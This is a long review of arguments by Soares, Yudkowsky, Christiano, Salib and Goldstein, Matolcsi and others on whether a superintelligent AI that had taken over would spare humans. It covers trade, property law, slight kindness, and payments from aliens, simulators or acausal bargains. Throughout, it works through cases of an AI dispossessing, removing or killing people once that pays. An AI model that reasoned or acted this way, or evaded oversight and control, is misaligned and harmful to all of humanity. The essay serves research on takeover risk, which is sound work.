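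Thompson's third case is a single dominant AI that nobody can escape. If it takes everything, people have no reason to keep producing, and its later income falls. The same inequality applies, so a patient AI taxes people but leaves them enough to keep working, and they survive, though without power. Thompson takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson's account of autocrats, who benefit when the people they rob prosper. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He extends the reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would provide food, education and health care if these raised output.

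The last case is an AI with only one opportunity to take anything. People who know this can produce just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance for goods that do not yet exist. Thompson adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, where weaker communities traded on credit with people who could have robbed them. If the AI is too impatient to wait for delivery, it ignores the people and they live at subsistence level.

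Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no means of exit, and the AI is short-sighted. His cases show that overwhelming strength and indifference are not enough to make an AI plunder people who keep producing something it wants. But every case assumes that the AI wants what people produce more than the space and energy they use to produce it. An AI that wanted only the zinc in the ground would not care whether people were willing to mine it. In the last case, Thompson assumes that people living at subsistence level are not worth robbing, but Soares thinks that an AI would gain energy even by burning the biosphere.

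If the AI has one more option, patience can become a danger. Suppose that it can pay *k* once to remove the people and then earn *M* in every period by working the land with its own machines. It prefers this to taxing them if

(*M* − *T*) / (1 − *δ*) > *k*.

Suppose machines would earn the AI 7 per period, taxing people brings in 6, and removing the people costs 20. An AI with a discount factor *δ* of 0.9 values the extra income at 10 and leaves the people in place. An AI with a *δ* of 0.99 values it at 100 and removes them. Patience therefore makes an AI more willing to replace people with something only slightly better, even though it also discourages the AI from robbing them for a short-term gain.

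### Whether human work would stay worth buying

Thompson defends his assumption in a footnote, arguing that even if a superintelligence were better than people at making zinc, it might leave the zinc to them because its mind could have more valuable uses, such as designing spacecraft. Soares replies to arguments of this kind that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner. The AI could also keep working on spacecraft and build a simple machine, with no more valuable use, to mine the zinc. To keep their jobs, people would have to take fewer resources to maintain than the best machine the AI could make for each job.

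Salib and Goldstein give some reasons why people might pass that test for a while. Human hands may be better than robots at some delicate tasks, and data for training machines to do certain kinds of work may be hard to get. AIs trained on human writing might even come to prefer that humans do particular jobs. That preference would protect people, but an AI that had it would no longer be wholly indifferent to whether they survived. The other two reasons depend on gaps in what machines can do, which a superintelligence would work to close.

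An employer who cares only about cost won't pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Suppose a person needs $50 a day to live. If the machine costs $200 a day, a wage between $50 and $200 can suit both sides. If it costs $20, any wage low enough to win the job is too low to live on. Comparative advantage ensures that the person is worth hiring at some wage, but that wage can be below subsistence, as Filan pointed out in the interview. Salib agreed, and said that a large enough oversupply of labour could push wages almost to zero.

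Economists disagree about how this would turn out. Salib and Goldstein cite the economics writer Noah Smith, who expects plentiful, well-paid human jobs because computing power will be too valuable to use on ordinary tasks. In the example, he thinks *c* will stay high. They also mention the Baumol effect, in which industries that still need slow human labour take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the American economy in the twentieth century for this reason. But the effect depends on how readily buyers will switch to what machines produce, and on whether there is work that machines cannot do cheaply. Salib told Filan that wages collapse quickly in some existing models of full automation and stay high for a long time in others.

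Low wages would not necessarily make people poor, because they could also live on rent and dividends. If humans owned 1 percent of an economy a thousand times as large as today's, their share would equal ten times the world's present output, even if nobody had a job. But an economic model of wages normally assumes that all exchanges are voluntary and that everyone keeps what they own, so it can't be used to predict whether the AIs would let landowners keep the land that earns them rent.

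### Whether AIs could agree to drop human claims

*The case for AI property rights*, by a blogger who writes as Guive, argues that property law would protect humans even if their labour became worthless, because AIs would rely on that law to deal with one another. If a group of AIs seized everything that humans owned, each would have to wonder whether it might be next, and all would have less reason to work and invest. Guive compares humans to Alaskans, whose state has private and public wealth of roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could win the war that followed. Guive thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. He also cites the collapse of the Russian economy after the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation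 and requisitioned crops.

A simple calculation shows what this argument needs. Suppose that humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth and that the AIs would divide it in proportion to what each already has. An AI's wealth would then grow by a fraction of roughly *h*, if *h* is small. Let *p* be the amount by which the seizure raises the chance that the AI will later lose everything in the same way. If we ignore the cost of the seizure itself, the AI is better off respecting human property when

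*p* > *h*.

If humans own 1 percent of everything, an added risk of just over 1 percent from taking it is enough to protect them, and a far smaller risk is enough if they own a billionth. People might therefore be safest once their share is so small that taking it isn't worth unsettling anyone.

The argument then depends on whether *p* is above zero. Guive recognizes that a single superintelligence with no rivals would face no such risk. He also considers AIs that coordinate well enough to take human property together and trust each other afterwards, but he doubts that AIs could manage this. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree, because they hide information from each other and cannot bind their future selves. AIs might show each other their code, but neural networks are so opaque that this would prove little. They might jointly build a new AI to enforce an agreement, but one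 of them could plant a hidden flaw in it. Salib and Goldstein are more worried about AIs that can easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, which is one reason they would not give AIs a right to reproduce.

The AIs might not need perfect coordination, however. They would need only a rule that protected every AI's property and no human's, and each AI would have to trust the others not to start taking property from AIs too. The line between humans and AIs is unusually clear. The Bolsheviks attacked private ownership in general, so every owner had reason to be afraid, but rulers have often robbed one distinct group while leaving others secure. Salib and Goldstein mention that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his debts to them came due. They also describe a case that supports Guive, in which the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, and foreign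 merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not recover loans from a debtor in prison.

Guive examines the dispossession of Native Americans, which Yudkowsky cites as proof that conquest can be more profitable than trade. Guive replies that when Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees, other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the Indian wars became more costly. But those costs arose because other potential victims could still fight. American settlers did not conclude from the broken treaties that their own land titles were worthless. If AIs took all human property at once, no other humans would be left to lose trust in them, so any similar loss of trust would have to come from AIs that thought they could be dispossessed next. An AI that expected newer and more capable AIs to replace it might well think so.

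Guive thinks expropriation is more likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly confronts human society, as Europeans did in Tasmania. If many kinds of AI enter the economy gradually, their savings and contracts will depend on the same courts and records as ours. He also thinks denying AIs any rights would give them a common cause against humans.

Even if change were gradual, AIs that came to control governments could lawfully take human property. A tax on idle wealth that rose slightly every year would alarm other owners much less than a sudden seizure. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments today rarely tax foreign companies and non-citizens into ruin, even though these groups have little or no political power, because doing so would destroy the gains from dealing with them. That restraint protects foreigners who still produce something.

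## The case that a very small amount of care is enough

Trade and property law protect people only while an AI gains by trading and obeying the law. People with nothing left to offer would need an AI that gives some weight to their wishes as ends in themselves. Christiano argues that a real AI may well do this, and that the weight, *w* in the earlier notation, would need to be only slightly above zero. His argument applies to an AI with preferences about the world at large, even if its other preferences have nothing to do with people.

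### Christiano's argument from kindness

Christiano made the argument in a comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* (2023). He accepts Soares's narrow claim that an AI would not come to value a universe of diverse, flourishing minds by default. He objects to a further claim he finds in Soares's and Yudkowsky's writing, that an AI will care so little about people either way that it will use them for their atoms.

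Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist, and about what those agents themselves want. Someone who only liked how cows look might be happier with better-looking cow-shaped objects. A kind person wants the actual cows to get what they want, and tries not to do anything to them that the cows would find perverse if they understood it. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend this way. If the agent's mind works more like an economy of smaller agents with competing aims, he counts the fraction of them that are kind.

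Given his estimate of what an AI would gain by killing humans, it would be enough for the AI to spend between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources on kindness. At a trillionth, the AI might destroy people's bodies and keep records of their brains, but he thinks nobody would have to die at a billionth. This assumes that the AI sets aside a share of its resources for kindness, rather than weighing kindness against all its other preferences for each unit.

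He then argues that humans, the only highly intelligent beings anyone has observed, spend much more than a millionth of their resources on what weak beings want. Anyone confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth is therefore confident that it would be at least a million times less kind than humans.

One objection is that we chose to ask about kindness because we happen to have it, so our having it is poor evidence that AIs will. Christiano agrees that it would be a mistake to expect AIs to like art because humans do. But any species that builds a powerful AI will want to know whether the AI will spare it, whether or not the species is kind. So he thinks we can count ourselves as a fair sample of one.

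He also argues that a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose that an AI has *n* preferences and that each has an independent chance *q* of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If the AI has a thousand preferences and *q* is one in a thousand, the chance that at least one preference is kind is about 63 percent. If the AI divided its resources evenly among its preferences, a thousandth would go to the kind one, which is a million times the billionth that Christiano thinks is enough.

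But nobody knows *q*. If it were one in 10¹⁵, even a trillion preferences would give only about one chance in a thousand. The preferences may not be independent either. Those that come from the same training could all lack kindness for the same reason, and then having more of them would not raise the chance.

Finally, Christiano says that selection would hardly affect a preference this weak. An AI that diverted a trillionth of its effort to helping weak beings would do just as well in training as one that didn't, so training would not push toward or against the preference. Whether the AI had it would depend on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learning process to one solution over others that score equally well. Christiano thinks our guesses about these biases are so poorly grounded that one real example of a kind mind is better evidence.

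As Soares paraphrased it, the argument starts from about a 50 percent chance that kindness will appear again. Pointing to the peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent, especially for such a weak preference.

### How people treat weaker beings

Christiano gives no figures for human kindness, but spending on conservation provides a rough check. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, and a millionth of that is about $100 million. Governments, companies and charities spend roughly a thousand times as much, over $100 billion a year, on conserving nature. However, some of this money protects water supplies, fisheries and tourism, and much of the rest goes to species and habitats, regardless of what individual animals might want. For example, conservationists poison the rats on whole islands to save rare seabirds. An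 AI that valued humanity in this way would keep the species going, but might cull people when it thought there were too many.

Protected areas cover about a sixth of the world's land. Wild animals there can mostly live as they like, which is closer to what Christiano means by kindness. But these areas tend to be high, steep, dry or remote, so people often gave up little by protecting them. That is enough for Christiano's argument, because he claims only that people will make a trivial effort for weak beings.

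People also spend money on individual animals. One American charity, the ASPCA, takes in more than $300 million a year, about three millionths of world output, and uses much of it to rescue and treat pets. The money goes mostly to dogs and cats, whose ancestors people bred to be useful or pleasant to live with.

Farming is the main evidence against human kindness. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for every human, and catch roughly one to two trillion wild fish. Most of the land animals are chickens. A chicken raised for meat typically lives in a crowded shed for about six weeks, and people would not keep it this way if they gave much weight to what it wants.

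Christiano says people kill cows to get something else they want, and would not do it for arbitrarily small reasons. Suppose that better housing for hens adds two cents to the cost of an egg. A hen lays about 300 eggs a year, so the housing costs $6 per hen, or about $48 billion a year for the world's roughly eight billion laying hens. That is nearly 500 times a millionth of world output. Factory farming shows that human kindness is weak, but a society could refuse to pay this much and still be willing to spend far more than the millionth of its output that Christiano's argument requires.

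People sometimes leave a weaker group alone because that is what the group wants. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, who probably number a few hundred at most, attack visitors with arrows, and India forbids anyone to land there. India could easily take the island, which makes up about a fifty-thousandth of its territory. But the islanders are human, which may explain much of India's restraint. British colonists on the neighbouring islands showed little restraint, and the diseases and violence they brought killed most of the indigenous people there.

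In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one participant argued that Christiano overestimates human kindness because it varies so much. St Francis preached to animals, while other people have had no kindness for anyone outside their own group. Humanity's overall kindness is an average over billions of different people. If copies of a single AI ran the whole economy, there might be no such averaging, and the outcome would depend on whether that AI had a trace of kindness.

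### Soares on pseudokindness

Soares calls the quality Christiano describes "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" has too many other associations. He accepts that a trillionth of an AI's resources could give people alive today a decent chance of an enjoyable future, provided the AI used them to satisfy people's preferences in precisely the right way, but he thinks this condition is very demanding.

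An AI that wants to satisfy people's preferences has to decide what those preferences are. It could grant every wish that fits within an energy budget, though perhaps only the most careful people would survive their own wishes. It could go by what people say or by what they do. It could also work out what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls their coherent extrapolated volition. Soares asks whether satisfying a baby's preferences would include letting it grow up. He thinks an AI could answer such questions the way we would if it wanted to, but that few possible forms of pseudokindness would make it want to.

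Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might copy everyone's brain into a simulated world and leave them there, letting the first person to master the controls become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and don't expect an AI to care even this much.

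Christiano thinks a kind agent could avoid disaster without great difficulty. When people hate the help they get, the helper normally tries something else. He imagines humans about to meet a weaker species that can speak clearly and has preferences about as coherent as ours. He thinks people who cared slightly about such creatures, and had no reason to kill them, would not impose a change that the creatures considered as bad as death. Respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their independence, and a helper doesn't need a theory of extrapolated volition to see that people don't want to die.

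Soares replied that he was thinking more of help people would accept than of help they would hate. People with inconsistent preferences might agree to each of a series of changes and end up with a life they would have rejected at the start. He mentioned teenagers who might permanently commit to their foolish philosophies if they had the power. Another participant answered that anyone worried about harming aliens in this way could leave them alone.

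Soares doubts that humans would leave weaker beings alone, because he thinks we aren't "pseudokind", meaning content to help such beings get what they already want. He might pay $5 for all fish to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become wiser creatures that understood friendship. He expects that if we met a young alien civilization, we would teach it the meaning of friendship and not just fulfil its desires. He thinks an agent that cares about something can easily spend less than a millionth of its resources on it, because the agent may prefer something similar and spend them on that instead. An AI that cared slightly about existing humans might care slightly more about an improved version of them.

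On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that people cared a little about wolves but cared more about something that wasn't quite a wolf, so they bred dogs. He added that people say they care about nature, but with better technology they might eliminate the parasites that eat their way out of living mammals, or at least give them anaesthetic saliva. Similarly, a commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* said he wishes chickens well and would spend a large fraction of his resources to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens.

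These examples make it plausible that a kind AI would want to change us, but they are weaker evidence that it would kill us. People bred dogs and wiped out wolves across much of their range, but wolves still exist, and people have reintroduced them to some of the places they had lost. The man who could accept a world without chickens did not say he would kill the chickens alive today. Another commenter pointed out that humanity's wish not to die out is so simple and deep that almost any method of reading our preferences should detect it.

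Soares changed his mind slightly during the exchange. He came to think there was at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would keep the people who already exist and warp them in some direction it prefers. He still expected an AI to leave people dead, though he wasn't sure he would put the probability above 90 percent. His reply is therefore a stronger argument against expecting a good future than against expecting survival.

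Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this exchange took place, thinks an AI of roughly human ability might have something like kindness, but he doesn't expect it to last in a form that helps us. As an agent learns more and reflects, ideas such as "existing", "weak" and "preference" may come to seem confused. People who stop believing in sky gods don't feel they have become cruel to the gods. Similarly, an AI might conclude that kindness gives no special place to the beings that happened to exist when it was built. Habryka suspects he would reach this conclusion himself.

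Christiano answered that this is a claim about how human values develop, and that he doubts people who reflected for long enough would give up 99 percent of their kindness to existing beings. Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness would foresee the danger and guide its own development towards something it still recognized as kind. Habryka replied that the AI might be satisfied with a result that horrified us.

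### Where human kindness came from

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. As Christiano summarizes his view, our ancestors needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship explicitly. The people around them were usually allies, and they understood one another through empathy. Later generations took up religions and moral beliefs for reasons particular to their history. Evolution also changed us little after we became clever enough to replace kind habits with calculation. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky might give aliens a 5 percent chance of being nice and AIs made by machine learning almost none.

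In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how empathy arose. Early humans had to predict friends and rivals whose brains were too complicated to work out from scratch. Because their own brains were similar, they could do this by imagining themselves in the other person's place. The imagining was not fully separate from their own feelings, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares think friendship, romantic love and family love then blurred together into a general goodwill.

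We can imagine intelligent aliens who never developed kindness toward non-relatives. If they were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, evolution might have made them care about relatives in exact proportion to the genes they shared, so that a relative who shared half their genes mattered four times as much as one who shared an eighth. Such aliens might form alliances only through shared genes or explicit agreements. Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* also argues that other minds could achieve what kindness achieved for our ancestors without being kind.

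Accidents of culture also shaped how widely humans care about others. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Christian universalism, the belief that one God made all people, with an important role in ending most slavery. They would like to think that humanity could have reached the same conclusion without that belief, but they see little evidence that it would have. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1 percent of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves.

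Christiano thinks a long list of causes makes kindness less surprising. If ten things about humans happened to make us kinder, other minds will probably have some features of their own that make them kinder. Humans could easily be an extreme case if kindness had a single cause, but the effects of many independent causes of similar size tend to average out. With ten causes, the typical variation relative to the average is about a third of what it would be with one.

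This calculation assumes that each cause can produce some kindness on its own. Suppose that each of ten conditions holds independently in half of all minds. Then 1,023 minds out of 1,024 have a trace of kindness if any one condition is enough to produce it, but only one in 1,024 does if all ten are required. Christiano treats the causes as separate contributions, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe a chain of events that each acted on a particular kind of brain. They say a different species would have reacted differently to every event in our history.

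There is some historical evidence for each side. In the third century BC, long before Christian universalism, the Indian emperor Ashoka issued edicts protecting animals and limiting their slaughter. So more than one religious tradition led people to protect weak beings, as Christiano would expect. But Ashoka and the Christian opponents of slavery both had human brains and human empathy. If the other causes on the list all depended on that empathy, they were not independent, and whether an AI would protect weak beings would depend largely on whether it has anything equivalent.

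### What differs in machine learning

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would not develop empathy the way humans do. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors. It starts with a network that has no human-like brain to use as a model of other people. The network can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining its own toe, because it has no toes and feels no pain. They compare expecting it to become kind to expecting a robot arm to be soft and full of blood because human arms are.

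But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and nothing similar happened in evolution. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, discussed this difference in a December 2025 talk, speaking only for himself. Creatures shaped by natural selection did not necessarily have a concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not simply make them want it. A language model has learned human concepts such as goodness, so later training may be able to attach motives directly to those concepts.

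Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* that an AI can predict people without becoming like them. They imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She doesn't get drunk herself, and would predict them less well if she did. They say that an AI trained only on humanity's kind remarks might speak beautifully and move them to tears, but it would still be performing.

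The analogy of the actress in the bar shows that predicting a feeling doesn't require having it, but it doesn't establish what the AI would want instead. The actress had her own character before she entered the bar, whereas a new network starts with no motives and gets whatever motives it has from training. Drunkenness would also make her worse at her work, but slight kindness wouldn't necessarily make a network worse at predicting text.

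Carlsmith thinks AIs could turn out human-like, but he finds strange, alien motives plausible too, since machine learning produces odd behaviour and an AI's cognition is very different from ours. The human-like case rests on the idea that training may draw out one of the many characters that human writing makes possible, and that this character would carry human culture with it. It might have good values, but its situation would disturb a human being, so a human-like reaction to that situation could be dangerous.

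Companies also reward AIs for treating people well, or at least for appearing to. Christiano thinks this favours kindness at least as much as anything in our evolution did, since our ancestors often gained by being unkind. Yudkowsky expects the reward to produce something that only resembles kindness during training, just as evolution gave us a taste for sugar and fat that led our ancestors to eat well but led us to invent ice cream once we had the technology. Christiano finds this inconsistent, because Yudkowsky also explains how humans kept their kindness in conditions very different from those it evolved in.

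Evolution gave humans motives that now extend beyond their original purpose, and some of them help weak beings. Being kind to a cow, like eating ice cream, doesn't help us pass on our genes, but both come from motives that evolved because they did. The comparison with evolution therefore doesn't settle whether an AI would help weak beings.

Christiano found one argument for a difference between humans and AIs compelling. Evolution shaped humans mostly before they were clever, and he thinks we would eventually have become less kind if it had kept optimizing us afterwards. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. A clever AI can work out when treating people well benefits it and do so only then, so it no longer needs to care about them. But Christiano thinks training would remove kindness only if kindness was a disadvantage, and a trace of it would make no difference in most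 tasks. He agrees that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on tasks in which kindness was a serious handicap, such as contests that reward ruining a weaker opponent.

### Cruelty and the taste for power

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on decision theory, argued in the same thread that Christiano's reasoning applies to other human traits. If an AI could pick up a trillionth part of concern for weak beings, it could also pick up an equally small share of the enjoyment people get from watching their enemies suffer or from exercising arbitrary power. He said that, from a purely selfish point of view, he might prefer that a misaligned AI kill everyone rather than act on its mixture of desires toward humanity. He was thinking partly of possible copies of himself elsewhere in the universe, and he admitted he was very confused about how to weigh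 them.

The formula for kind preferences applies equally if *q* is the chance that a given preference is cruel. An AI that enjoyed dominating people would have a positive *w* and would keep them alive, though they might prefer to be dead.

Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with ours. He had set out to refute only the claim that AIs will kill us because they don't care either way. He also thinks machine learning selects for spite much less strongly than evolution did. Among our ancestors, a reputation for revenge could deter attackers, but he sees no benefit to an AI from spite in training. If an AI learned to make threats, he would expect it to do so as a means to something else. Dai answered that spite might develop when AIs train against one another, or when developers try to teach an AI a sense of justice, which could include a wish to punish.

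Reward during training seems to favour kindness over cruelty, because the people who rate an AI's answers usually prefer kind ones. Training on human writing favours kindness less clearly, since that writing contains plenty of cruelty. Carlsmith remarks that he wouldn't feel good about a human having unlimited power over the universe either.

Dai also worried that readers would misunderstand Christiano's estimate that a takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. They might imagine that in the other half of cases everyone lives happily in a small utopia, and so prefer the gamble to a long pause in AI development, during which they would probably die of old age. Christiano replied that he had said humans would lose control of the future in either case. Other participants noted that an AI might keep people alive as part of a bargain rather than out of kindness, and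 that a slightly kind AI might still harm people because of stronger preferences.

People could also live badly under an AI that was not cruel. Most of the suffering humans impose on animals comes from demand for cheap food, and very little from enjoying their pain. Farmed chickens vastly outnumber the wild birds they descend from because people have a use for them. An AI that had some use for living humans, but cared only one part in a trillion about what they wanted, could keep a great many of them in conditions they would hate.

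## The case that someone else would pay for human survival

An AI that has no use for people and doesn't care about them might still spare them if somebody else paid it to. Similarly, a logging company that doesn't care about forests will leave one standing if a conservation charity offers more than the timber is worth. In the earlier notation, *w* stays at zero and the payment makes *t* positive. This only works if the AI wants resources, because a problem-solver would have no use for the payment.

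Anyone paying for human survival would have to care about humans, have something the AI wants, and pay only if the AI spares them. Once an AI controls the solar system, nobody on Earth can meet all three conditions. Writers have proposed four other candidates: aliens, the operators of a simulation, humans in other branches of the world, and distant agents that reason much as the AI does.

### Aliens as buyers and judges

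In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. He also doesn't rule out that humanity ends up in an alien zoo. The aliens could pay with matter, territory or technology. An AI that expects to meet many civilizations needs only one buyer, even if most aliens have no interest in humans. But it has to believe that such a buyer exists and will pay more than it costs to preserve the people or their brain-states.

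The payment would come very late. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since otherwise they would already have conquered Earth. If both sides set out today at nearly the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by a millionth a year would value a payment made then at *e*⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², of its full amount. Only an almost perfectly patient AI would keep humans for this reason, and even that AI might not keep them alive, because it could scan everyone's brain, store the records and use the bodies for something else.

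Aliens might also judge the AI by how it treated its makers. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that humanity may have appeared early in cosmic history, in which case other expanding civilizations are likely to come later. An AI that expects to meet them would want them to trust it, and some might punish it for wiping out the species that built it. Killing humanity is irreversible, so an AI that is unsure what it will meet has a reason to wait.

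Sparing people is weak evidence of good character, however, because it takes so few resources. A treacherous AI would also spare them if being trusted would gain it more than a billionth of its resources. The aliens could still treat sparing people as a minimum standard and learn something from an AI that failed to meet it. An AI might also kill everyone and fake evidence that they were flourishing, which distant observers would find hard to check. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds, which would make the treatment of humans unnecessary as evidence. But an AI might not dare to let a stranger of unknown strength inspect its mind, so its conduct could still be useful evidence.

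### Matolcsi's simulation offer

The idea of influencing an AI through simulations goes back at least to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007. In Matolcsi's version, future humans build a superintelligence that does what they want and then settle a large part of the universe. They use some of their resources to simulate many societies that are about to build AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that can take over its world but hasn't yet built much more capable successors.

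When an AI takes over inside a simulation, the operators watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave the humans unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes smart enough to work out whether its world is real. If it passes, the operators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, whereas an AI that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

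An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If it passes the test, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it's simulated, so a paperclip maximizer should pass whenever it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above one in eleven. It can then conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will become more confident that its world is real, but by then it will already have bound itself not to harm the people on Earth.

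The cost may be much more than one planet, because sparing people could delay the AI's expansion. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is in a simulation of this kind, and *b* the share of resources that it would receive there, measured against what it could get in the real world. If *a* is small, sparing people pays when

*ab* > *g* − *k*.

Suppose that sparing people uses a billionth of the AI's resources and that *a* is one in a thousand. An offer of one part in 100,000 is then worth 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ to the AI, ten times the amount it would use to spare people. The table gives the AI's break-even offer under other assumptions.

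| Cost of sparing people | Chance of being in the simulation | Break-even offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | everything |
| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ (a month's delay, at Ord's rate) | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁸ (a year's delay, at Matolcsi's upper limit) | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |

The necessary offer rises tenfold if the cost rises tenfold or the chance falls tenfold. Matolcsi's limit for a year's delay is higher than Ord's figure because Matolcsi allows for aliens who might settle some of the territory first. He believes enough people want to protect their friends and families to fund payments of about one part in ten million. If sparing people cost the AI a billionth, it would have to put the chance above one in a hundred for that payment to be enough.

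The offer would not restrain an AI that was still fighting for control. If killing a large part of the population raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, its expected gain would be about a hundredth of everything it hoped to control, which is a thousand times the offer of one part in 100,000. Matolcsi proposes reducing the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI kills, but accepts that this would not stop it from using nuclear weapons if they helped it win.

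Soares argued in the comments that the operators cannot raise *a* by running more simulations if the AI cares about total resources. Suppose that humans keep control in only one world in a billion, but run a trillion simulations there. Simulated AIs then outnumber real ones by a thousand to one, yet together they can receive no more than the resources of that one world in a billion. Running more simulations on the same budget shrinks each payment in proportion. For such an AI, *a* is in effect the weight of the worlds in which humans succeeded and chose to pay.

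Matolcsi agrees, but he would still run many simulations with small payments, in case the AI doesn't maximize expected resources and gives more weight to what is probably true. He also concedes that an AI might dismiss the idea, as many shrewd people would, or might find so many possible operators with different wishes that it ignores them all.

### Bargains between branches

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits into branches that can no longer affect one another. If humans keep control of AI in some branches and lose it in others, those who keep control could devote a few planets to paperclips on condition that a paperclip-maximizing AI in one of the other branches leaves Earth alone. They can't send the AI an offer or see whether it complies, so each side has to predict what the other will do and act on that prediction. This is called acausal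 trade.

Whether an AI would take part depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to evaluate its options. Causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects, and nothing an AI does on Earth affects another branch. Under functional or updateless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its reasoning wherever anyone runs or accurately predicts that reasoning. An AI that used either theory might spare Earth because humans in other branches would compensate only an AI they predicted would spare it.

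Soares wrote *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) against the belief that agents of this kind are friendly and would leave humanity a few stars. He argues that such an agent cooperates only with agents whose choices depend on its own. Suppose people switch on an AI because they think there is a 50 percent chance that it will reward them. If they can't tell an AI that will from one that won't, they would have switched it on either way, so it doesn't owe its freedom to a promise. Soares also argues that humans can't get half the universe by promising simulated AIs less than half. Matolcsi accepts this, but he asks for one planet and offers more than one in return, which humans would hand over in worlds where they really did keep control.

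Soares also objects that there may be almost no worlds close to ours in which humanity succeeds. Someone may think humanity has a 20 percent chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20 percent of the branches that start from today. The uncertainty may be about how hard the problem is, and if it is very hard, nearly every branch fails. If success takes 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, the successful branches have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. Even if the humans in those branches gave away everything, they could not buy one star for the humans in the failed branches.

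By the earlier inequality, if sparing people takes a billionth of the available resources, humans who gave up everything could offer enough as long as success was no more than about 30 such events away, since 2⁻³⁰ is roughly a billionth. If they offered one part in 100,000, the limit would be about 13 events.

Matolcsi doubts that the outcome is so nearly fixed. Over a few years, chance affects who falls ill, which governments fall and whether a war stops chip production. He also sees no reason to count only branches that split off today, since the payers could come from branches that split off 200 years ago, or from any civilization similar enough to ours to think of the same offer. Soares agrees that 75 events would very likely be enough if they began 50 years ago, because quantum chance can change who is born. But he thinks distantly related civilizations have too many lost worlds to rescue,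 and the closely related ones that would care most about us are nearly all dead too.

How much each successful civilization must spend depends on the ratio of lost worlds to successful ones. If a tenth of all civilizations like ours keep control, each successful one has to cover nine failures, which takes about nine billionths of its resources. If one in a million does, each has to cover about a million failures, which takes about a thousandth. Matolcsi came to describe the plan as insurance, in which civilizations that don't yet know how competent they are agree that the successful ones will spend resources to save the rest. Soares replied that the premiums are high and that the members tend to fail together.

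He withdrew one argument after he and Matolcsi tried to agree on the terms of a bet. He had claimed that the payers could not tell civilizations that existed and failed from the far greater number that never existed, so they would waste almost all their payments. Matolcsi persuaded him that the payers could look for evolved species in their own territory and use those about to lose control of an AI as their sample.

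Soares thinks that aliens add nothing by testing such an AI in secret. Aliens who would secretly watch it give up one star for its makers and then reward it with two could instead arrive openly, buy the makers for one star and give them another. He regards the scheme as a complicated version of selling humans to aliens. But a secret test does add something if the AI never meets any aliens, because the AI may spare people in case someone is testing it.

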